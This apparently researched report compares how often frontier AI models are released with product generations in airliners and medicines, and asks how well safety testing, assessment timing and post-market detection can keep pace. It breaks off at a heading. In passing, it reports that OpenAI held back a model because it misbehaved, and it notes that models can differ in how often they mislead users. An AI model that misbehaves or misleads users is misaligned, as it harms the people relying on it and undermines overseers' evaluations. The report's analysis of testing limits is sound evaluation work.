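# How often new frontier AI models arrive, compared with product generations in older industries

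## What counts as a product generation, and which time spans matter

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available when it comes out. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models and replace them often. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent*, 2026). It began releasing the successor, GPT-6 Astra, 56 days later, on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

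Airliners change far more slowly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, for the first Boeing 737 on 15 December 1967, according to its *Type Certificate Data Sheet A16WE* (2005). In February 2026, 58 years later, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Type-Certificate Data Sheet UK.TC.A.00004 for Boeing 737* (2026) still covered both that first model and the recent 737 MAX aircraft.

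The difference matters for safety because testers need time to examine a product, and rare faults tend to turn up only after many people have used it for a while. If the next version arrives before this evidence is gathered, the evidence will describe a product that users are already leaving. How much of it still applies to the new version depends on how much the maker changed, which version numbers don't reliably show.

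### Generations and derivatives

Very few products are entirely new. Albers, Kempf and colleagues (2024), in *The reference system in product generation engineering*, cite an earlier survey in which only 7% of product engineers' activities went into purely new development, while the rest reused something. In their account, engineers develop each part of a new product by carrying over an existing part, keeping its working principle but changing attributes such as its shape or size, or switching to a different working principle.

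Pfaff, Götz and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Perspective on System Generation Engineering by the Example of the iPhone*, measure newness by dividing a product into subsystems and calculating the share that fall under each heading. They call a version a "variant" if it has a high carryover share and is sold largely alongside the version it came from. They caution that the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the product. The more subsystems on the list, the fewer changes of principle the analyst tends to find.

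The carryover share also doesn't determine which safety evidence remains valid after a redesign. If a kettle has ten parts and its maker redesigns only the thermostat, the carryover share is 90%. Old tests of whether the handle gets too hot are probably still valid, but old tests of whether the kettle switches itself off when it boils dry are worth very little, and a failure to switch off could cause a house fire.

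The useful definitions therefore depend on whether earlier evidence still applies. A **generation** is a product version different enough from the last that testers cannot assume evidence about the old one applies to it. A **derivative** is a version built on an existing design or trained model, for which testers reuse some earlier evidence. The boundary is a matter of judgement, and a version can be a derivative for one hazard and close to a new generation for another.

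Companies use these terms differently. In OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the number in a model's name marks its generation, while the names Sol, Terra and Luna mark capability tiers that can advance on their own schedules. Yet The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that the numbered versions between those two were built on earlier base models. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, and developers then train it further. Judged by how they were built, the versions in between look like derivatives. That doesn't settle whether earlier safety results held for them, because further training can change many of a model's behaviours at once, and a neural network has no parts list to check for changes.

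### The time spans

Five time spans recur in any comparison between industries, and they are easy to confuse.

| Time span | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Generation interval | the release of one version | the release of the next in the same line |
| Development time | the start of work on a version | its release |
| Assessment time | the start of a tester's or regulator's work on a version | a supported judgement on it |
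| Detection lag | a version's release | the discovery of a serious fault in it |
| Service life | a version's release | its withdrawal or replacement |

**Operating experience** is the record of how a version behaves in real use. It is a quantity rather than a time span, and each industry counts it in its own unit, such as flight hours, patients, reactor-years or conversations. **Pre-deployment evaluation** means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release.

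A fair comparison of release dates has to stick to one kind of release, because OpenAI has given recent models to selected organisations before the public. It gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, about two weeks before the public got it, and according to its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, it also opened that model to selected organisations first. The 56 days between the two models run from GPT-5.6's public release to Astra's limited one. The interval between the two limited releases is 69 days, and the interval between the two public releases is somewhat more than 56 days, since OpenAI planned to open Astra more widely over the days that followed.

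Service life can also differ from the interval between releases, because an old version may stay on offer after its successor arrives. The Next Web reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, the older GPT-5.2 Thinking was still available and due to retire on 5 June 2026. Detection lag can be measured only for faults that somebody has found, so the newest version of a product will look free of faults partly because people have had little time to find them.

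### How slow projects can produce frequent releases

A short interval between releases does not mean that development was quick. OpenAI says Astra combines years of research, although it came out only weeks after its predecessor. This is possible because a company can work on several versions at once. Albers and colleagues note that before a company releases its next product, it is usually already developing that product's successor, and sometimes the one after that.

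The arithmetic is that of a queue. Little's Law, which Little and Graves, in *Little's Law*, present as a tool for managers, relates the average number of items in a system to the rate at which they arrive and the average time each one spends there. The Project Production Institute's *Little's Law* applies it to engineering projects: the rate of output equals the number of projects in progress divided by the time each takes. Turn that upside down and it gives the interval:

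generation interval = development time ÷ number of versions in development

If each version takes 24 months and a company always has twelve under way, it will release one every two months on average. This calculation uses Little's law, which relates long-run averages in a stable system, so it can't be used to predict the date of any one release. It also counts the twelve projects as separate, though in practice they may share a base model and much of their staff. For a derivative, it is unclear whether the 24 months should start with work on the derivative itself or on the model underneath it.

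The drawback of overlap is that lessons from use arrive late. In the same invented company, version 2 is already 22 months into its 24-month development when version 1 reaches the public, so what users discover about version 1 can influence only the last two months of work on version 2. Version 13 is the first version developed entirely after version 1's release.

### Two ratios

A six-month safety study is quick for a product that changes every ten years but too slow for one that changes every two months. Dividing the study's length by the time between generations puts such cases on one scale.

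The **assessment ratio** is the assessment time divided by the generation interval. If assessment starts on release day, a ratio below 1 means that it finishes before the next version is released. For example, if a hypothetical product has a new version every 8 weeks and a tester needs 12 weeks to assess it, the ratio is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, and the tester finishes four weeks after the next version has gone on sale.

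If one team tests every version in turn, the delay grows by four weeks with each version. The verdict on version 1 arrives 12 weeks after its release, the verdict on version 2 after 16 weeks, and the verdict on version 6 after 32 weeks, on the day version 10 comes out. A second team would clear the backlog, but each verdict would still take at least 12 weeks. Hiring more testers therefore lowers the ratio of testing time to release interval only if they can split up the work on one version. Some work can't be split this way, since twelve people can't observe a year of use in a month.

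Early access helps more directly. If the tester in the example gets the product five weeks before release, the verdict comes seven weeks after release, just before the successor arrives. That is still too late to inform the release decision, which would require giving the tester the full 12 weeks before release.

The **detection ratio** is the detection lag divided by the generation interval. It shows how many later versions ship before anyone knows of a fault. Suppose a new version ships every 8 weeks and users find a serious fault 20 weeks after release. The ratio is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5, so two later versions are already out and a third is four weeks away. If the product changed once a year, the ratio would be about 0.4 and no later version would have shipped.

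The ratio counts all versions released before the fault was known, including any that don't have it. A later version may have lost the fault by accident if the maker replaced the part responsible, though it seems safer to assume that derivatives inherit it. A good assessment ratio also doesn't guarantee a good detection ratio, since an assessment can finish on time and miss the fault.

### The rule of three

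If *n* independent uses pass without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented this rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

If each use fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* uses in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), and any higher failure rate would make a clean run of that length even less likely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this value of *p* is roughly 3/*n*. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the exact formula to put the rate below 1 in 10 after 29 clean trials, below 1 in 100 after 299, and below 1 in 1,000 after 2,995.

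Suppose testers run an AI model through 600 conversations and see no failures. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3/600, or 1 in 200. If the public has a million conversations a day with the model, the test is compatible with as many as 5,000 failures a day, though the true number might well be zero. It is a mistake to treat the limit as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make side effects nobody observed look more common than they are.

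The time between generations limits how low this ceiling can go. A tester who can run 10,000 independent trials a week completes 80,000 in eight weeks. If all of them are clean, they support a ceiling of about 1 in 27,000, and better analysis can't lower it using those trials alone. A year of the same work would bring it to about 1 in 173,000.

A clean test is weak evidence about rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) measures this evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. It compares a model that fails at a given rate with one that fails half as often, over a test of 520 trials. If the given rate is 1 in 10,000, a clean result provides about 0.04 bits of evidence for the safer model, while a single failure provides about 0.96 bits for the less safe one.

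All of this rests on assumptions, and AI testing strains each of them.

The uses have to be independent. If the 600 conversations are really 20 scripts, each repeated 30 times with different names, and a failure depends only on the script, then *n* is closer to 20 and the exact limit is 14%. The uses also have to be representative. *R-BED* requires trials drawn from the conditions in which the system will operate. Testers who write polite questions learn little about how the system handles users who persistently try to break it. Testers also have to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to check how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long, whenever a study reports zero harms. If testers catch only half the failures, 600 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 300 would with every failure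 caught.

The rule also works only if testers have defined the failure in advance and seen no cases of it. Real tests of AI models usually turn up some failures, and the worry is about kinds nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for that case. Testers keep drawing inputs and updating an upper limit on the chance that the next one will reveal a new kind of failure. They stop when the limit drops below a threshold chosen beforehand. Because the limit depends on the test results, a company with a set launch date can't know in advance whether testing will finish in time.

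Last, the product must stay the same. A new generation resets *n* to zero, and a derivative resets it only partly. The plain rule is too crude for derivatives because it ignores everything known before the test began. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against using such limits for caution, since they can backfire when later decisions rely on them. It recommends explicitly including all available information in the calculation.

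In a rough version of that approach, each clean use of the old version counts as some fraction of a new one. Suppose the old version had 6,000 clean uses and the derivative has had 600. The limit is 1 in 200 if the old uses get zero weight, 1 in 1,200 at half weight, and 1 in 2,200 at full weight. The choice of weight can therefore change the limit by a factor of 11, and the 600 new trials give little evidence about which weight is right.

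Frequent updates add a risk even when every version is tested. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) considers AI systems that carry out statistical analyses and are updated repeatedly. Suppose a bad update has a 5% chance of passing its test. In the worst case, where every update is bad, the chance that at least one has passed exceeds one half after 14 updates. That takes a little over two years at one update every eight weeks, and fourteen years at one a year. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.5% postpones this point to 139 updates. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the stricter level also replaces 3/*n* with about 5.3/*n*, so each version would need about 77% more trials without a failure to support the same upper limit on its failure rate.

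## Frontier AI models: release dates, intervals and time in service

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 about 29 months later, on 7 August 2025. GPT-6 Astra followed after another 13 months, on 3 September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came 14 months after Claude Opus 4. At both companies, these whole-number versions arrived more than a year apart.

But both companies also released several decimal-numbered models between the whole-numbered ones. Counting those gives intervals of about two months.

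### The gaps between named releases

The OpenAI dates below come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks software release and end-of-support dates. The Opus dates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, except for the Opus 5.5 date, which comes from the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* ("A new flagship every six days on average! ...", 2026).

| OpenAI model | Released | Days since previous | Anthropic model | Released | Days since previous |
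|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | – | Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 97 | Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 29 | Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 57 |
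| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | 60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | | | |

The median gap between OpenAI releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is 56 days, and adding GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't change it. Leaving out GPT-5.3 Codex, a specialised programming model, merges two gaps into one of 84 days and raises the median to 66.5 days. The median for Opus is 70 days.

In these two lines, whole version numbers arrived more than twelve months apart, and each named release came within four months of the previous one. None of these intervals falls in the six to twelve months that people often give for a new generation of frontier AI. At the median rate, a tester who planned on that gap would see OpenAI make three to six named releases during it.

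Google's Gemini line fits the common picture better. Epoch AI dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to the end of March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November, 232 days later, though Google released two revised versions of 2.5 Pro in between. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed after another 93 days. For the next six months, all of Google's new Gemini models were in the smaller Flash tier, with 3.5 Flash in May, 3.6 Flash in July and 3.7 Flash 23 days later. According to 新智元, Google began pretraining its next series, Gemini 4, in July.

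The 75-day interval between the two Astra models would probably have been shorter if OpenAI had kept to its plans. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, notes that the company had just held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misbehaved. If it had come out with GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the interval would have been 26 days. OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and replaced it a week later, the shortest interval in the record.

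Anthropic had not released another Opus model by early December 2026, but had started a second line of large models, Claude Fable, in June. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives each current model an earliest retirement date one year after its release, which puts the release of Fable 5.1 at 1 September and Fable 5.2 at 9 November. The gaps between Fable releases were therefore 84 and 69 days.

### Why counts across companies come out so much shorter

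Much shorter intervals than these are widely cited. Segreto (2026) counted the flagship models of seven companies in *The Release Clock* and found an average of 38 days between releases in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. 新智元 counted flagships from OpenAI, Anthropic and ten Chinese developers and found a new one roughly every six days.

Both counts are correct, but they measure the whole industry's output. When several companies release models independently, their rates add up:

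1 ÷ industry interval = sum over companies of (1 ÷ company interval)

Seven companies that each release a model every 56 days will together release one every 8 days on average. If seven more companies join at the same pace, the industry's interval drops to 4 days, even though no company has sped up. Segreto calls this a composition effect and shows that individual companies are much slower than the industry as a whole. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic averaged 29 days between flagships and OpenAI averaged 35. These intervals are still shorter than those in the table, probably because Segreto counts more than one model line per company.

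Anthropic's releases also look more frequent when its model lines are counted together. It released an Opus or Fable model eight times from February to November 2026, with a median gap of 42 days. Within each line, releases were always at least 42 days apart.

Which interval to use depends on the purpose. To judge whether a study of Opus 4.8 will still describe the current Opus model, a reader needs the interval between Opus releases. A government institute that hopes to test every frontier model has to plan for the interval between releases across all developers, and the size of its staff matters as much as their speed.

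### Is each release a new generation?

Developers first produce a base model through pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. They then adjust the base model in a stage often called post-training, using examples of good answers, human or automated ratings, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A developer can repeat post-training on the same base model and release the result under a new version number.

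By that standard, most of the releases between GPT-5 and GPT-6 are derivatives, because GPT-5.5 was apparently the first of them with a new base model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* likewise calls that model an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol.

How far each step went is a separate matter. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single scale of general capability, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These are the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026, before it had results for the newest models:

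| OpenAI model | ECI | Change | Anthropic model | ECI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | – | Opus 4 | 143.0 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | −0.4 | Opus 4.1 | 144.4 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | +3.7 | Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | +5.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | +2.9 | Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | +0.3 | Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | +2.2 | Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | +1.8 |
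| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | +2.4 | Opus 5 | 161.6 | +3.9 |

Score gains vary widely between releases, and version numbers don't reliably indicate their size. GPT-5.1 scored about the same as GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 scored almost nine points higher than GPT-5. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each gained more than Opus 5 did, despite its new whole number. GPT-5.5 had a new base model but gained 2.2 points over its predecessor, less than GPT-5.2 had gained on an older base.

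Some of this unevenness is noise. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's score runs from 154.6 to 158.4, so a difference of a point or two between releases may not be real. Epoch AI finds that the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 56 days between releases would bring a gain of only about 2 points. A company that releases more often will show smaller gains even if the pace of its research hasn't changed.

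A model's behaviour can change even when its overall capability improves only slightly. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol gained only 4 points on the firm's overall index, but it gained 12 points on a test of command-line work, and its hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge fell from 60% to 54%. A measurement of GPT-6 Sol's error rate was therefore out of date within a week.

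Software developers have run into the same problem. According to 新智元, some had tuned their applications for Opus 5 and switched to Opus 5.5 two months later. A setting that turned off the model's extended reasoning now produced an error, and the default effort level had dropped from high to medium. Opus 5 had already made some older instructions counterproductive. It checks its own work unprompted, so telling it to do so made it check too much.

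Other releases mainly change the price. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A price cut can matter for safety because many more people may then use the model.

Calling every named release a new generation would be an exaggeration. On capability, the case is weakest for GPT-5.1 and strong for GPT-5.5, which has a new base model. A capability index can't show whether safety evidence from one version applies to the next, because two models with the same score may differ in what they refuse to do or how often they mislead users. Testers need to repeat at least part of their work on each version to find out how much of the old evidence still holds.

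### How long a model stays ahead

GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year. Epoch AI found that no model since has led for even a third as long, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. That is shorter than the median gap between releases in either company's line, as one would expect, because a rival's release can end a lead as well as the developer's own.

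The count of 17 is not very reliable, because a new leader needs only a slightly higher score and Epoch AI's updates to its estimates can change which model led. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points in Epoch AI's September data. Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in an earlier set of scores but 0.8 points ahead in the September set. The difference between a year and seven weeks is far too large for such details to explain, though GPT-4 was also unusually far ahead of its rivals when it came out.

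### How long a model stays in use

Many users move to new models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models have a half-life of six weeks, based on data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. Most of Vercel's AI traffic went to models less than two months old. If the half-life means that a model's traffic halves every six weeks, about a sixteenth of it is left after 24 weeks. Vercel's customers are software developers, who can often switch models with a small code change, and a hospital or a bank may well take longer.

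Chatbot users often don't decide when to switch models. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, four months after the model's release. 新智元 reported that OpenAI would remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October, less than six months after its release.

Models last much longer in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses them. GPT-5.1 will stay there until 1 April 2027, almost 17 months after its release. But service lives in the API have become shorter. GPT-4 was available for 43 months, and GPT-5 will have been available for 16 when OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December 2026. At Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus lasted 22 months, Opus 4 almost 13 and Opus 4.1 exactly 12.

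Companies that resell access may drop a model earlier than its developer does. In July 2026, GitHub announced that it would withdraw Opus 4.6 from the models offered in its programming assistant, Copilot, on 1 September, when the model would be seven months old (GitHub, 2026). Anthropic had promised to keep it on its own platform until at least February 2027.

A service life several times longer than the generation interval means that many versions are in service at once. Little's Law, which gave the number of versions in development, works here too:

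versions in service = service life ÷ generation interval

With a service life of about 16 months and a release interval of 56 days, OpenAI should have about nine versions in service at once. In early December 2026 it had nine of those in the table. Opus, at about 13 months and 70 days, should have between five and six, and it had six. A serious fault found a year after a version's release may therefore still affect users, even if most people have stopped using that version.

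Retiring models also limits research. Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones, and it acknowledges that researchers then lose access to them for ongoing and comparative studies. It switched off Opus 4.1 one year after releasing it, so a study that needed access to the model could have run for a year at most. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI gives at least six months for its general models and three for specialised ones, unless safety or legal concerns require faster retirement. At its median release interval, OpenAI would release three more models in six months.

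### Why the intervals became shorter

Segreto argues that intervals have shortened partly because companies stopped saving up improvements for an annual flagship and began to ship them as they went along. A company can make that change only once, so Segreto doubts that intervals will keep halving every year unless something else speeds up, such as training runs or research.

Changes in training probably made smaller releases worthwhile. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, arrived. In the same months, developers were also using more reinforcement learning after pretraining and more computing power for each answer, and Epoch AI can't separate the effects. If a large share of the gains comes from post-training, a company can release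 them without waiting for a new base model.

More frequent releases can make progress look faster, because each new record appears in the data sooner. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing straight lines between successive record scores, so that frequent releases carried no extra weight, and still found the acceleration. It was clearest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

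Competition gives companies a reason to release improvements early. Segreto expects a company that slows down to lose customers to its rivals within months. The short spells at the top of the ECI are consistent with this, but having more companies at the frontier would also produce them on its own.

新智元 points to another cause, AI's growing role in AI research. It cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August. By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 times as many eight-hour days as the human researchers.

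The release dates give this explanation mixed support. The Opus gaps averaged 82 days up to April 2026 and 53 days after that, as one would expect if Claude's work were speeding up its successors. But OpenAI's average gap rose from 52.5 days up to March 2026 to 64 days since. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in late September, the later average would have been about 51 days, almost the same as before. OpenAI's two shortest gaps, of 28 and 29 days, both ended by early March.

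Timing also weakens the argument. Work on the models released in September 2026 began well before August, so AI's share of research in August can have had only a limited effect on them. Any larger effect would appear in later releases.

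## Medicines: ten years of development and the exceptions for frequent change

In the United States, a company must test a new medicine in people before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will decide whether to approve it for sale. A new drug typically takes eight to ten years from its first human trial to approval. After that, its active molecule stays the same for as long as it is on sale. A company that wants to sell a better molecule has to run separate trials for it.

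### From the laboratory to approval

A company first tests a candidate molecule in cells and animals, mainly to learn how the body handles it and which doses are poisonous. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, puts this stage at about 31 months. The company then sends the FDA its results and a plan for human trials. It may begin the trials 30 days later unless the agency objects.

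Phase I trials mainly test for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers. In phase II, researchers give the drug to patients to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. Phase III trials usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in larger groups and supply most of the evidence for approval. The participant numbers below are typical figures from the FDA's guide for patients. The durations, for 2011 to 2020, come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

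| Stage | Typical number of participants | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | up to several hundred | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory process | – | 1.3 years |

After phase III, the company submits its trial results, manufacturing data and proposed label to the FDA. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. For a new molecule, it then aims to decide on approval within ten months, or within six if the drug has priority status because it could greatly improve the treatment of a serious condition. The targets are about twelve and eight months when counted from submission.

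Reviews used to take much longer. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the median review time was 26.6 months in the years before 1992, when drug companies began paying fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and 9.9 months from 2012 to 2022. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a review takes 829 days longer if the FDA doesn't approve the drug in the first round.

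### Where the ten years go

The most recent median for the whole clinical path is 10 years, for 2025, from IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials for drug makers. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials, gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024. IQVIA (2025) had put the 2024 figure at 9.3 years, so a change of a few months between years may not mean much. Brown and colleagues found a median of 8.3 years among 405 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, with a range from under 5 to over 20.

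The regulatory process takes only about an eighth of the time in the table. Even if the FDA decided instantly, a new drug would still need around nine years of clinical development.

Much of that time goes to enrolling patients, gaps between trials and the regulatory process, rather than to waiting for the drug to act. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, according to the IQVIA executive. If each of the three phases needs that long, enrolment alone takes about four of the ten years. The gaps between trials added up to about 17 months in 2024, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by three months in 2025. Adding 1.3 years for the regulatory process brings the total to about seven years, which leaves three for treating patients, following them and analysing the results. This is a rough calculation, because researchers start treating the first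 patients while they are still recruiting others, and small phase I trials probably fill faster.

The part of drug development that depends on biology is hard to shorten without giving up evidence, because nobody can learn in three months whether a drug extends life by two years. But under its accelerated approval programme, the FDA often accepts an earlier sign that a drug will probably help, such as a shrinking tumour. Brown and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval spent about three years less in clinical development. Priority review, which only speeds up the FDA's own work, shortened review by 103 days but had no statistically significant effect on the total time.

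Experience also speeds development. Vertex, a US drug company, won approval for its fourth cystic fibrosis product in October 2019, 20 months after its third. The new ingredient spent 1,043 days in clinical development, compared with more than 2,000 for each of the company's earlier products. Vertex could release the two products so close together because it developed them in parallel, much as AI companies do, but the FDA still assessed each one before patients could buy it.

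AI has so far done little to shorten drug development. Epstein and Niazi, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, argue that as molecules are discovered faster, trials and approval will limit the pace. The early data fit this. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies succeeded in phase I, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. In phase II the two groups succeeded at about the same rate, and development across the industry slowed in 2025.

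### What comes to light after approval

Ten years of development still leaves some of a medicine's risks undiscovered. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, by Downing, Shah and colleagues, measured how often this happens and appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2017. The study covered all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, including 183 conventional drugs and 39 biologics, or medicines made from living organisms (HealthDay, 2017). It tracked safety events after approval until 28 February 2017, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years.

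The researchers counted three kinds of event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and an FDA safety communication. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 new drugs have safety issues after FDA approval* puts the number of affected medicines at 71, or 32%. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

Of the 123 safety events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and only three were withdrawals (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). Most of the affected drugs stayed on sale, and doctors prescribed them with better information, so the finding doesn't mean that a third of new drugs were unsafe. Downing told Brennan that the analysis couldn't show whether the "right number" of problems was being found.

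The true number could be higher, because companies don't always finish the studies they promise. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

The size of the trials explains part of the delay. Most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, according to earlier Yale research described in KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about 1 in 333, so up to 3,000 of a million people taking the drug could have it. A six-month trial also can't detect harm that takes two years to develop, however many patients it enrols.

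Fricker, reporting on the study for the cancer news site ecancer, gives event rates of 60% for psychiatric drugs and 21.4% for drugs against cancer and blood diseases. Events were also more common among drugs with accelerated approval and among those that the FDA approved close to its deadline, but drugs that it reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than the rest. A plausible explanation is that reviewers finish early when the evidence is clear and run up against the deadline when it isn't, but the study can't establish this because drugs were not randomly assigned to fast or slow reviews.

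A later study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covered 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them, or 69%, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. This share is not directly comparable with Downing's much lower one, because the later study also counted ordinary new warnings on the label, which made up most of its cases.

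A warning that comes after four years is still useful in medicine, because patients are taking the same molecule that the trials tested. AI models change too quickly for such a late warning to be useful. OpenAI's median interval between releases is 56 days, so at that rate it would release 27 later versions before anyone found a fault that took 4.2 years to detect.

### Flu vaccines: new strains every year

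The FDA lets some products change often without new full trials. The oldest example is the influenza vaccine. Flu viruses mutate so fast that manufacturers usually have to update the vaccine every year. Each February, the World Health Organization recommends strains for the next northern winter. The FDA then chooses the strains for US vaccines, and manufacturers have about six months to produce the doses. A trial to show that the new version prevents flu would have to run through a winter, and by the time it ended the virus might have changed again.

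The FDA therefore treats the new version as a change to the existing licence. The manufacturer replaces only the strains and keeps its production process, the amount of active ingredient per strain and the approved age groups. It has to show that the new vaccine contains the right strains at the right strength and meets the usual purity standards, but it doesn't have to repeat the trials that supported the original licence. A manufacturer needs clinical evidence to use a substantially different process.

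This works better for safety than for effectiveness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that vaccination cut the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by about 60% in the winter of 2010–11 but by only 19% in 2014–15, when many of the circulating viruses no longer matched the vaccine. Researchers can measure a vaccine's effectiveness only once people are catching flu, so each year's vaccine goes on sale before anyone knows how well it will work.

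The safety assumption has failed at least once. In 2010, the Australian manufacturer CSL used its usual process to make flu vaccine from new strains, and an unusually high number of young children had fevers and convulsions after vaccination. Australia suspended flu vaccination for children under five that April. Other companies' vaccines with the same strains didn't cause the problem, and CSL had used its process for a long time. Investigators concluded that the reactions came from the combination of the new strains and CSL's method of breaking up the virus.

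### Change plans for AI-enabled medical devices

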